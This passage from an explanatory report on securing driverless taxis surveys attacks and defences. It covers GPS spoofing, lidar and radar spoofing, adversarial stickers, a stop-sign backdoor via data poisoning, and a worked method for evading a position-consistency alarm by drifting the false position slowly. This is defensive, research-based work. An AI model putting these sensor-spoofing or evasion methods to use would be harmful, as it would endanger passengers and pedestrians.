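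Boeing's engineers moved the helicopter's existing mission software onto seL4 in stages. They first ran all of it inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer. This added no security, but it let them split the software into compartments and rewrite the most critical ones. The camera software, which still had flaws, stayed in its own compartment. Finer compartments would have isolated the parts more strongly, but would have required more rewriting and more communication between them.

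DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) reports that the red team then attacked the helicopter for six weeks and failed. DARPA next gave the team access to the camera compartment, but the team could not break out of it. In February 2017 the team tried again while the helicopter was in flight with two test pilots on board. The attack did not affect the flight, and the pilots noticed no loss of performance. The red team had all the code and documentation, which makes this better evidence than a trial in which the attackers start with nothing. However, only one team carried out the attacks, and DARPA was reporting on its own programme.

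Klein and colleagues are more cautious than DARPA, which calls the containment mathematically guaranteed. They had proofs about the kernel and its configuration, but only an informal argument that these made the whole aircraft secure. The proofs rely on assumptions about the hardware and don't cover information leaks through timing. When they wrote, the full chain of proofs was up to date for only one processor architecture. Much of the critical new software used a programming language that prevents certain errors, which made it robust but didn't prove that it behaved correctly.

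A taxi is also harder to secure than the helicopter. The helicopter's camera was not critical to flight, so the engineers could treat it as hostile, but a taxi needs its cameras to brake for pedestrians. A kernel can stop compromised camera software from rewriting the brake controller, but not from falsely reporting that the road is empty.

### Proofs written by AI

Proving software correct used to take a great deal of labor. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) puts the effort for seL4 at 20 person-years, or one person-year for every 500 lines. Mainstream cars contain up to 100 million lines, according to Uptane. At the same rate, proving 100 million lines would take 200,000 person-years, so HACMS had good reason to prove a small kernel and contain the rest of the code.

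In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann expected AI to change this. A language model can produce a wrong proof, but a small proof checker will reject it and the model can try again. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem published proofs that Claude had written for 123 open-source libraries. They started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to find crashes but can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. For 239 of these tests, Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), and Claude patched some bugs along the way.

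Comparing a few weeks with 20 person-years overstates the saving, because the seL4 proof covers everything the kernel does, while a program proved to exit normally can still accept a forged signature. The new proofs also apply to single-threaded programs on a model of Linux and RISC-V, a processor design, so a car with different processors would need different proofs. That may not be a problem for long, because eight days later Leip (2026) presented a proof about a complete program for x86, a much more widely used design, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*.

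Even so, writing proofs now takes much less effort, and more of the work lies in deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. A correct proof does not rule out mistakes in these. Symbolic Software (2026) reports three bugs in the verified code of libcrux, a cryptographic library, two of them in the mathematical specification. It published them during a public dispute with the library's developers, who had said that nobody had found bugs in that code.

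For the taxi company, the best place to spend money on proofs is probably the parsers, the routines that convert incoming data into a form the car can use, because they handle whatever an attacker sends. DARPA links roughly 80 per cent of the vulnerabilities in a standard public catalogue to parsing. Even a partial attempt at proof can be worthwhile. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated system that proved over 1,200 theorems about three existing programs with almost no human work, and found real bugs in a drone autopilot.

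### The Unitree robots

Some machines on sale lack much more basic protection. In October 2025 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme and a colleague received a Go2, a robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree, and within two days they found a way to take it over. Laflamme (2026) explains in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* that the robot accepted internal messages without authentication, so anyone who could reach its network could run their own program on it with full control. In a second attack, someone with access to the Android app that controls the robot could alter the actions stored there. Unitree issued a patch for the second attack in February 2026. Laflamme expects the first flaw to remain in the education versions because of their purpose, which is presumably to let buyers program the robot themselves.

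In August 2026 Laflamme disclosed two ways to take over Unitree's G1 EDU, a humanoid robot. One required access to a nearby network, and the other required only Bluetooth range and an ordinary Unitree account, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). In the Bluetooth attack, the robot accepted the first set-up messages without pairing. Later steps needed a secret key, but Unitree's cloud service gave a robot's key to any valid account without checking that the account owned the robot. With the key, an attacker could reach the Wi-Fi set-up code and exploit a memory error there to take full control of the computer that moves the robot.

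An ownership check would have blocked this route. A separate computer for wireless set-up would also have blocked it, or at least kept the attacker away from the legs. Proofs like Claude's could have ruled out the memory error, but not the missing ownership check, because the cloud service gave the key to the wrong person without crashing.

Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026, before the disclosure. Like Sprint's block for the Jeep, the check required no action from owners but left the flaw in the machine. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Unitree released new robot software on 1 September that should block the attack, though Laflamme had not tested it. He had also warned that one hacked G1 could infect the next, but he had tried this with only two robots in one room.

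Other makers have similar problems. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacking conference, analysed 255 published weaknesses specific to robots. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that attackers could use 65.5 per cent of them over a network with no login and no action by the user. Only 49.8 per cent had a confirmed fix, compared with 90 per cent for AI software. Researchers chose which machines to examine, so these figures may not be typical of all robots.

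### Repairs and ageing parts

Defences against attackers can also block legitimate repairs. If each control unit has its own key and the Director checks that key against a database, an independent garage may be unable to fit a second-hand brake controller. The taxi company could ask the carmaker for repair keys that work only on its fleet, but it would then have to protect those keys from theft.

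Old hardware can be hard to update securely. Uptane lists several obstacles, including processors too weak for public-key cryptography, too little storage to undo a bad update, and cars that stay offline so long that they miss a change of keys. Some units will also be too weak for the stronger encryption that networks are starting to adopt. Uptane doesn't allow over-the-air updates for a unit that can't verify anything, so the car has to go to a workshop to have it fixed. At two hours per car, one such fix would take 2,000 hours of labour across the fleet.

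The company can reduce these costs by paying for spare memory and computing power when it buys the cars. It should also get a written commitment on how many years the maker will supply signed updates and who will hold the signing keys if the maker closes. Otherwise it could own 1,000 working taxis whose software nobody can repair.

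## Securing sensors and satellite navigation

A taxi can hit a wall if its sensors supply false measurements, even if its computers run only genuine, well-tested software. Sensors turn physical signals, such as light or radio waves, into numbers, and most accept any signal of the right kind, whatever its source. Someone at the roadside with a laser or a transmitter can therefore feed a car false measurements without breaking into its computers. Secure boot and message authentication don't help, because the numbers come from the car's own sensor. Engineers can make the signal harder to imitate, or compare it with other measurements that the attacker would have to falsify separately.

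### Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its orbit and the exact time of sending. A receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite, and needs four satellites to solve for the three coordinates of its position and the error in its own clock. The satellites are more than 20,000 kilometres away, so their signals arrive weaker than the background radio noise, and a small transmitter nearby can jam them. Spoofing takes more skill, because the false signals have to imitate several satellites at once and be consistent with a single position.

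A spoofed receiver keeps reporting a position that is wrong, whereas a jammed one usually reports that it has no position. The European Commission (2025) wrote that users, including airlines, were experiencing errors of hundreds of kilometres every day, especially around the Baltic, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East, and often did not realise it.

Interference has continued since. On 9 November 2026, about 80 aircraft lost GPS for 19 minutes, according to HEXBIRD's *GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026*, which places the source at sea level north of the Dutch island of Texel. RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) points to a Russian ship. Martinsen's *140 fly ramt af jamming* (2026) reports 140 affected flights between Denmark and Britain, with a Russian warship at the centre. This may be a wider count of the same event. Katola's *GPS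 jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (2026) describes two large waves of jamming across northern Europe that month. One Finnair flight had to climb away from its approach to Kuopio, then landed on time from another direction.

In November, jamming near the Strait of Hormuz was targeting up to 1,000 ships a day, and shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation (Harding, 2026, *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*). The area is a war zone, and in August UKMTO had judged physical attacks there a greater concern than electronic ones (*Voluntary Reporting Area Overview*, 2026). Interference also happens outside war zones, and one night in January it affected seven ships approaching Long Beach (Haley and Goward, 2026, *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*).

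Worldwide totals are less reliable. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that the UN's aviation agency recorded 36,253 events in the 21 months to September 2024, or about 1,700 a month, and that another group estimated 41,000 spoofed flights in one month. One event can affect many flights, so the two figures aren't comparable. Daily averages can also hide short attacks. A widely used public map of interference stayed green despite the 19-minute attack over the North Sea.

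### Antennas, inertial sensors and signed signals

A directional antenna can block some interference before it reaches the receiver. It combines the signals from several small antennas so that anything from a chosen direction cancels out. With four small antennas, it can usually cancel up to three jammers. It can also reveal spoofing, because genuine signals arrive from all over the sky, while a single transmitter's signals all come from one direction. Directional antennas are bulky and expensive, and reflections from buildings interfere with them, so they probably suit ships and aircraft better than taxis.

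Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation inside the vehicle and need no outside signal. From a known starting point, software can add up these measurements to estimate the current position, a method called dead reckoning. But small errors grow quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the estimate 18 metres out after a minute and 1.8 kilometres out after ten. Wheel sensors slow the growth, but dead reckoning still works best as a short-term check on satellite navigation. If the satellite position jumps 200 metres in a second and the inertial sensors register no such movement, the jump is false.

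Signatures make the satellites' messages hard to forge. Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), the signature service of the European Union's Galileo navigation system, was declared operational on 24 July 2025. The European Commission's *How Galileo OSNMA helps counter GNSS spoofing* (2025) describes its development, which took more than a decade. The service is publicly funded, and anyone with a suitable receiver can use it for free.

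With OSNMA, a satellite sends its navigation message with a short tag calculated from a secret key. About 30 seconds later it broadcasts the key, which the receiver uses to check the tag. By the time an attacker learns the key, receivers no longer accept new tags made with it. The receiver can also trace each key back, through a one-way calculation, to an earlier key that Galileo has signed. The receiver needs a roughly correct clock of its own, because otherwise an attacker could send it old messages or forge new ones with keys that are already public.

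The tag protects the content of the message but not its time of arrival, and the position depends on both. Genuine signals that an attacker records and immediately rebroadcasts will therefore pass the check. A receiver that picks up only the rebroadcast will calculate the position of the antenna that recorded the signals. An attacker who can delay each satellite's signal separately has more control over the calculated position, since a delay of a tenth of a microsecond adds 30 metres to a measured distance. A signature doesn't protect against jamming either, as GeoConnexion's *New Galileo service adds another layer of protection against GNSS interference* notes, because a jammed receiver has no message to check.

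Galileo is preparing a second service that will authenticate the signal used to measure distance, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*. That should make false signals harder to generate, though it may not stop a very fast rebroadcast of real ones. EUSPA's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* says OSNMA will later cover GPS data too. Until then, a receiver that uses both systems takes in unsigned GPS messages. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) rules out safety-critical use of OSNMA unless certified systems complement it. The taxi company can treat a valid signature as evidence of a car's position, but it needs other evidence as well.

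### Lidar attacks on moving cars

Lidar measures distance by timing the echo of a laser pulse. Light takes 67 nanoseconds to reach an object 10 metres away and return, so a false pulse that arrives after that delay creates a point at that distance where there is nothing. A flood of pulses can hide the real echoes, making an object disappear from the data.

Earlier physical experiments had reached at most 5 km/h and 15 metres. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, a conference paper from February 2025, attacked a car travelling at 60 km/h from up to 110 metres away. Their roadside device tracked the car's lidar automatically. A pedestrian stood beside the lane while a person drove the car past, and the team measured how often detection software missed the pedestrian. Braking from 60 km/h takes 20 metres, not counting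 reaction time, so a car has to detect the pedestrian before that point. These are the results at 60 km/h for two lidar models:

| Distance to pedestrian | Ordinary lidar: attack succeeded | Ordinary lidar: pedestrian detected with no attack | Lidar with pulse fingerprinting: attack succeeded | Lidar with pulse fingerprinting: pedestrian detected with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
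| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |

The main defence is pulse fingerprinting. The lidar appears to send its pulses in pairs with a varying gap, and to reject echoes without the right gap. The researchers had to develop a more complicated attack to overcome this, but it still worked well at long range. Its 50 per cent success rate at 20 to 30 metres is hard to interpret, because the software missed the pedestrian about half the time at that distance even without an attack.

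The team also attacked a small vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving program. It drove into an inflatable car at 5 km/h, and in another trial it was travelling at 15 km/h and stopped for a phantom wall. This vehicle had an older lidar with predictable pulses. No autonomous car crashed at full speed in these tests, but together the two sets of results make such a crash plausible.

Lidars that vary their timing at random can defeat attacks that depend on predicting the next pulse. Makers introduced random timing and fingerprinting to stop lidars interfering with one another, and Sato and colleagues want them to strengthen both as security features. Eye safety limits how far they can go, because doubling the number of pulses would double the laser power, which could harm people's eyes. The attacks that hide objects leave a distinctive scatter of random points, which software should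 be able to detect.

Fingerprinting may not help against attacks that bypass the laser. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used electromagnetic interference to disrupt a lidar's electronics and hid objects in 167 of 200 measurements. The attacker had to stay within 4 metres of a car moving at less than 10 km/h. Better shielding might reduce this risk.

Lidar also helps a taxi find its position by matching its surroundings to a map. The company is counting on this as a backup if someone jams satellite navigation. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) attacked this kind of positioning, but assumed a vehicle that didn't check its position against inertial sensors or satellites. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues made such attacks more effective in cities, where buildings normally give the lidar plenty to match. They also found that comparing the lidar position with inertial dead reckoning detected the attack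 and reduced the position error.

### Radar and cameras

Car radar transmits radio waves whose frequency rises steadily. The difference between the outgoing and returning frequencies gives an object's distance, and changes across successive waves give its speed. A transmitter that imitates the returning wave can create a false vehicle. *Securing Autonomy for Contested World*, a set of slides by Pajic from Duke University, describes MadRadar, a 2024 attack that could add false objects and hide real ones without inside knowledge of the radar. Radars can vary their waves unpredictably to make imitation harder. Software can also check whether an object's distance and speed are consistent. For example, an object approaching at 10 metres a second should be a metre closer after a tenth of a second.

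The easiest attack on a camera is to cover the lens with paint, mud or a sticker. (The next section covers altered signs and images, which the camera records correctly but the model misreads.) Choudhry and Das (2026), in *REVIVE*, simulated such damage on 500 images, and a standard detection model found only 59 per cent of the objects. When they repaired the images by copying the missing part from a clean, perfectly aligned picture, the figure rose to 97 per cent, but a moving car rarely has such a picture. When the system chose a repair method for each type of damage and passed on every repaired image, detection fell to 30 per cent. Adding a quality check raised it to 61 per cent, about the same as with no repair, and the check needed the clean original. The more dependable defence is to detect the blockage, rely on other sensors for a while and send the car for cleaning.

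### When several sensors help

Most driverless cars combine data from several sensors, a process called fusion. An attack on one sensor can still succeed if the software relies too heavily on that sensor. *SoK* (2025), a review of how sensor attacks affect driving, links several lidar attacks to collisions or drifting only where fusion relies mainly on lidar.

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in five models that combine cameras with radar. The researchers simulated eight attacks on the camera and three on the radar, one sensor at a time. Moderate interference with the camera severely reduced performance even though the radar data were intact. Attacks on the radar did much less harm, partly because the models depended mainly on the camera, but that dependence also means the radar can do little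 to correct a false camera image.

An attacker can also exploit what a sensor measures badly. A camera measures an object's direction precisely but its distance poorly, so a car in the image could match lidar points anywhere in a cone extending from the lens. In 2022 Hallyburton and colleagues placed false lidar points inside that cone, in front of or behind a real car. The points matched the camera image but gave the wrong distance to the car. Pajic reports that this worked in simulation against Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, and that a few false frames were enough to make a car seem to accelerate towards the vehicle under attack. According to Sato and colleagues, the physical experiments in that research used a stationary target within 5 metres.

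Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, went further and falsified both camera and lidar data. They inserted a matching image and cluster of lidar points into 400 recorded street scenes, 20 to 40 metres ahead of the car. The detection software accepted 342 of the 400 phantoms (85.5 per cent), including 88 per cent of the cars and 83 per cent of the pedestrians. This result probably overstates the danger on a real street, because Khan and Hasan edited the data directly, using objects copied from other scenes, and built no attack equipment. The detector was also a type designed for lidar points, so the false lidar data may explain most of the phantoms' success.

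A real attacker would have to make both false signals appear in the same place, within about a tenth of a second, while the car moved. If the car also had radar, the attacker would have to fake a third matching signal. Extra sensors help when they work on different physical principles and the software treats disagreement as a warning. One bright light may blind two cameras facing the same way. There is less evidence about attacks on sensor fusion than about attacks on single sensors. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that only a few examined fusion.

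### The consistency test

Suppose a taxi predicts its position each second from its inertial and wheel sensors, then compares the prediction with its satellite position. Normally the two differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The software divides the difference by 2, squares the result and raises an alarm if the score is above 3.84. Random errors alone trigger the alarm in 5 per cent of checks.

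The alarm goes off when the disagreement exceeds about 3.9 metres. A 3-metre disagreement scores (3/2)² = 2.25 and passes, while a 6-metre disagreement scores (6/2)² = 9 and sets off the alarm.

One false alarm in every 20 tests is far too many to act on. A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each testing once a second for 16 hours a day, would produce almost 2.9 million false alarms a day. If the company waits for five in a row, the number falls to about 18, provided each error is independent of the last. Errors in a city are often related, because a tall building reflects signals for as long as the car is beside it. The company would therefore need to measure the rate on the streets where its taxis drive.

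An attacker can avoid the alarm by moving the false position slowly. Each prediction starts from the car's last estimate, which the software corrects a little towards each satellite reading. If it corrects by a fifth of the disagreement every second, and the attacker shifts the satellite position sideways by 20 centimetres a second, the car's estimate ends up following the false position about 1 metre behind (0.2 ÷ 0.2). A disagreement of that size scores only 0.25. The table leaves out random errors. With them included, the alarm rate would rise only from 5 to about 8 per cent.

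| Time since attack began | False shift in satellite position | Error in the car's estimate | Score against the car's own prediction | Score against a separate lidar position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1 m | 0.5 m | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 20 seconds | 4 m | 3.2 m | 0.24 | 4 |
| 60 seconds | 12 m | 11.2 m | 0.25 | 36 |

After 20 seconds the car's estimate is wrong by almost the width of a lane, and the ordinary test has hardly registered it.

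A test over a longer window uses the average disagreement. Averaging partly cancels random errors but not a steady drift. The standard deviation falls from 2 metres for a single reading to 2/√25 = 0.4 metres for the average of 25 independent readings. A steady 1-metre disagreement then scores (1/0.4)² = 6.25, which raises the alarm.

This takes time, and the attacker can respond by shifting the false position more slowly. At 5 centimetres a second, the disagreement settles at 0.25 metres, and the software needs 400 readings to reach the same score. By then the false position has moved 20 metres, compared with 5 metres in the faster attack. Longer windows therefore catch smaller drifts, but may catch them too late. The last column of the table shows a better check, which uses a lidar position that satellite readings never correct. With the same assumed standard deviation of 2 metres, this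 check raises the alarm after 20 seconds. To avoid the alarm, the attacker would have to shift the lidar position by the same amount at the same time.

If an attacker can falsify all the data that a control system uses, there may be no statistical test that can reliably detect the attack. Pajic calls an attack ε-stealthy if the false sensor data are so close to normal that no test's chance of detecting the attack exceeds its chance of a false alarm by more than ε. His group proved that, under certain conditions, an attacker can push the machine arbitrarily far off course while keeping ε arbitrarily small. The main condition is that the machine is stable only with constant correction, as many drones are. The practical defence is to keep at least some measurements out of the attacker's reach, even if they arrive only occasionally.

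### What to do after an alarm

A disagreement between two position sources doesn't show which one is wrong. With a third independent source, the car can ignore the one that disagrees with the other two and keep driving. For example, it can ignore the satellite position when lidar and dead reckoning agree on a different one.

Pajic describes a drone that follows a similar plan when someone attacks its inertial sensors. It switches to an estimate based on its other sensors, brakes, steadies itself close to a hover and then resumes its flight. In a test with half-second attacks every two seconds, the drone repeatedly detected them and recovered. The backup estimate was less accurate than the normal one, but the attacks didn't affect it.

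A car needs to respond faster when a pedestrian may be hidden from its sensors than when its own position is in doubt. Sato and colleagues recommend slowing down as a simple measure, although they regard the wider problem of recovery as unsolved. Braking distance increases with the square of speed, so a car that needs 20 metres to stop at 60 km/h needs only about 5 at 30 km/h. In their tests at 30 km/h, the attack on the ordinary lidar hid the pedestrian 78 per cent of the time between 20 and 10 metres away, so the software would still have had some chances to detect the pedestrian while there was room to stop.

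But if every alarm caused a safe stop, an attacker could halt taxis just by triggering alarms. In the earlier threat analysis, 20 car-hours were lost because the jammer stopped 20 cars for an hour. If those cars had instead driven out of the jammed streets at half speed, taking ten minutes, they would have lost less than two car-hours in total. As with intrusion alarms, the company could keep immediate stops for the clearest cases, in this case when the car can't rule out a collision.

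Phantom obstacles are harder to handle, because ignoring a real wall is much worse than stopping for a false one. A taxi could slow down early, check its camera and radar as it gets closer, and send the images to the control centre for review. If several taxis report a phantom in the same place, the centre can reroute the others and ask the police to look for the device. Alarms from different cars can also help locate a jammer, much as HEXBIRD used data from many aircraft to trace the North Sea source. The company should investigate clusters of alarms before making the test less sensitive, because an attacker may have caused false alarms to prompt that change.

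## Securing the models that perceive and decide

A car can misread a stop sign that its camera recorded perfectly if the model that interprets the picture makes an error. The model consists of millions of numbers that training has adjusted until its answers match a large set of examples, so engineers have no written rules to check for such errors. An attacker can look for inputs that the finished model gets wrong, or tamper with the examples before training.

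### How attackers mislead a model

Suppose the taxi's model calculates a score for "stop sign" from the 150,000 colour values in a small image. Changing one value slightly barely affects the score. But an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate whether to raise or lower each value to reduce the score, then change them all slightly at once. If each change lowers the score by 0.0001, together they lower it by 15, which may be enough to change the model's answer. The altered image, which looks the same to a person, is the simplest form of adversarial example.

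A sticker on a real sign is harder to design because it covers only a small part of the image and the camera captures it from changing distances and angles and in different light. The attacker therefore makes strong, visible changes inside the sticker and tests the pattern on many photographs. Someone without a copy of the car's model can design the pattern on a similar public model and hope that it also works on the car's.

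Data poisoning takes place before or during training, when an attacker adds examples to the training data that teach the model something false. The most worrying version plants a hidden trigger, also called a backdoor. For example, the attacker could add pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square in one corner, labelled as speed-limit signs. The trained model would read ordinary stop signs correctly and misread only those with the square. Routine tests would miss this because their pictures don't contain the square. Signed updates don't help either, since the company would be signing a model that already had the trigger in it.

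Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, trace adversarial attacks to early work on spam filters. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that neural networks for recognising images had a similar weakness, and a year later Goodfellow and colleagues published a fast method much like the calculation above. Road signs soon became a popular target. *Rogue Signs* (2018) describes drive-by tests at about 10 miles an hour, in which a laboratory model gave the attacker's chosen answer in 96 per cent of the frames where it detected an altered sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports what it calls the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, in this case the sign-recognition system installed in a car.

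### Traffic signs and production cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the NDSS 2025 security conference, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling US brands. The researchers used three published attacks to design stickers meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from the cars. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using two public AI models. Not every car recognised both signs, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and AI model. They tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park in afternoon sun. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when a driver would have needed it.

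Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations failed every time. The other two, both stop-sign attacks on the same car, succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers.

Part of the explanation may be that many cars keep signs in memory after detecting them. Wang and colleagues put a sign in view of each car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars had kept the sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, whereas laboratory studies usually report an average over many frames.

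Suppose a car has six independent chances to detect a stop sign, and a sticker defeats each one with a probability of 50 per cent. The sticker hides the sign all six times with a probability of 0.5⁶, or 1.6 per cent. A false sign that fools the model half the time needs to succeed only once in six chances, which has a probability of 98.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested attacks outdoors on laboratory models and allowed for the system's memory of earlier detections. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, allowing for memory reduced the success rates of the three hiding attacks from 57, 87 and 48 per cent to 7, 45 and 5 per cent. A false-sign attack reached 88 per cent by the same kind of measure.

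Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The one car without it also resisted all six attacks tried on it, while the car that failed had it. The stickers may have transferred badly to most of the commercial models. Later stages of the driving software can also correct a mistake, but they don't always. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made more than 70 per cent of detections fail without affecting the complete driving system. It also cites an attack in which patches on the road surface pulled a car out of its lane before a driver could have reacted.

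The 6.7 per cent figure offers the taxi company limited reassurance, because it is an average over different cars and the company's 1,000 cars are identical. If its model resembles the one that failed, a sticker could work on every car in the fleet. An attacker could also hire a taxi repeatedly and try new patterns until one worked. The company's map of permanent signs would help here. However, the tests used driver-assistance systems at walking pace, so the results may not carry over to driverless cars at normal speeds.

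### Attacks on drones and driving models

Some recent attacks work on commercial products. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on drones that follow a person at a fixed distance. Such a drone draws a box around the person in its camera image and moves closer when the box shrinks, to keep it the same size. The researchers printed a pattern on an umbrella that made the tracking software shrink the box to part of the umbrella, so the drone kept approaching.

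The best patterns designed with full knowledge of the software brought the drone close enough to crash in every trial with two tracking models, from starting distances of 6 to 12 metres. For safety, a person carried the drone in these trials and moved it as the software would have. The team then tried the umbrellas on three commercial drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, without inside knowledge of their software. The umbrellas drew these drones closer, and in demonstrations the drones crashed or the team caught them with a net gun. Tracking may be easier to attack than sign recognition because each error moves the drone closer, where the pattern is larger and clearer.

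*Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack on driving models in which a car ahead displays a series of patterns that steer the victim along a route the attacker chooses. Both cars obey traffic rules throughout, so nothing looks wrong to an onlooker. In simulation, the attack diverted the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. The researchers also made it work on a small model car, but not on a full-size vehicle. An attack on the taxi company's cars could therefore succeed without causing a collision. A check on whether each car is still following its planned route would catch this attack, provided the check used the map and not the camera model.

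### The maritime experiment

Walter and colleagues compared several defences on data from an uncrewed boat off Plymouth, in England. The boat's three sources of information were a camera, radar, and the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity and position. A separate model looked for vessels in each source. The researchers then added three checks that the other sources showed the same vessel, that the positions agreed, and that details such as size matched. The last check would fail, for example, if AIS reported an oil tanker where the radar showed something the size of a buoy.

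Each check raises or lowers the model's confidence by a fixed amount, and the result can't go below 0 or above 1. If a false vessel starts with a confidence of 0.7 and fails three checks worth 0.3 each, its confidence falls to 0. The table gives the mean squared error, where lower is better. Being 70 per cent confident in a vessel that isn't there, for instance, counts as an error of 0.7², or 0.49.

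| Situation | No defence | Cross-checks | Other defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.17 | 0.12 | – |
| Changes spread across the image | 0.50 | 0.32 | JPEG compression 0.20; added noise 0.50 |
| Patch aimed at the camera model | 0.25 | 0.00 | Adversarial training 0.20 |
| One false radar or AIS contact | 0.51 | 0.00 | – |
| Three false contacts | 0.64 | 0.51 | – |
| Five false contacts | 0.62 | 0.44 | – |

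The cross-checks did best against attacks on a single source. That is unsurprising, because the patch fooled only the camera model, and the radar and AIS showed nothing there. The cross-checks helped much less against several false contacts, perhaps because the contacts could seem to confirm one another. The extra checking raised the average processing time from 0.10 to 0.28 seconds, though the researchers hadn't optimised the code. A taxi at 60 km/h travels 3 metres in the additional 0.18 seconds.

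JPEG compression is a simple input check that discards fine detail, including some of the attacker's changes. It worked better than the cross-checks when the changes were spread across the image, but its results varied more. It can also erase a distant boat along with the attack. Researchers showed in 2017 that attackers can design changes that survive compression.

Adversarial training adds correctly labeled attacked images to the training data. Walter and colleagues added 197 patches, which made up about a tenth of the data, and retrained the camera model. This reduced the error only from 0.25 to 0.20 and slightly lowered accuracy on normal images. A larger and more varied set of attacks might have helped more, but each addition requires more training, and the next attacker may use a pattern unlike any of them.

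### Combining models

The taxi company could also run several different models on the same camera image and accept an answer only when most of them agree. The drone study by Xie and colleagues gives some idea of how much this might help, because it tested each umbrella pattern on both its target model and others. The strongest patterns scored 54 per cent on average on the model they were designed for but only 4 per cent on others. A simpler set, some of which looked a little like a standing person, scored 34 and 13 per cent.

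An attacker who knows about all the models can look for a pattern that fools them all, though this should be harder than fooling one. Three models also need roughly three times the computing power, and the car needs a sensible way to respond when their outputs conflict. The company would probably get more protection from a camera and a radar than from three models sharing one camera.

### Certified robustness

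Certified defences mathematically guarantee that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the model's answer. The best-known method for large models is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original image has little effect on that answer because the noise largely drowns it out.

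The size of change that the method can guarantee against is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is a lower limit on how often the model gives the most common answer, and pB is an upper limit on how often it gives any other answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so

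R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The 0.64 is a distance between two images, calculated by squaring the change in each colour value, adding the squares and taking the square root. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who changes all 150,000 values equally can change each by only 0.0017 before reaching that distance. This is less than half of one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. The guarantee therefore covers the nearly invisible changes described earlier.

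A sticker changes the image by far more than the guaranteed distance. Changing a single pixel by 0.5 in all three colours gives a distance of √(3 × 0.25), or 0.87, which already exceeds the limit. A sticker of 10 by 10 pixels that changes every pixel by the same amount gives 8.7, almost 14 times the limit. The model might still read the sign correctly, but the certificate no longer guarantees it. Even within the limit, the certificate guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, not that it is correct.

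The method also takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 noisy copies of each image and 20 images a second, the model would have to run 20,000 times a second. More noise gives a larger R if the model's confidence stays the same, but it also makes real signs harder to read. Other certified methods are designed for patches and suit this threat better, as long as the patch is no larger than the assumed size.

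### An independent limit on speed and distance

Another approach accepts that the model will sometimes be wrong and limits what the car can do as a result. The second computer described earlier could enforce a simple rule: the car must always be able to stop within the distance that this computer's own radar shows to be clear. If v is the speed, t the reaction time, a the braking deceleration and d the clear distance, the rule is

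vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d.

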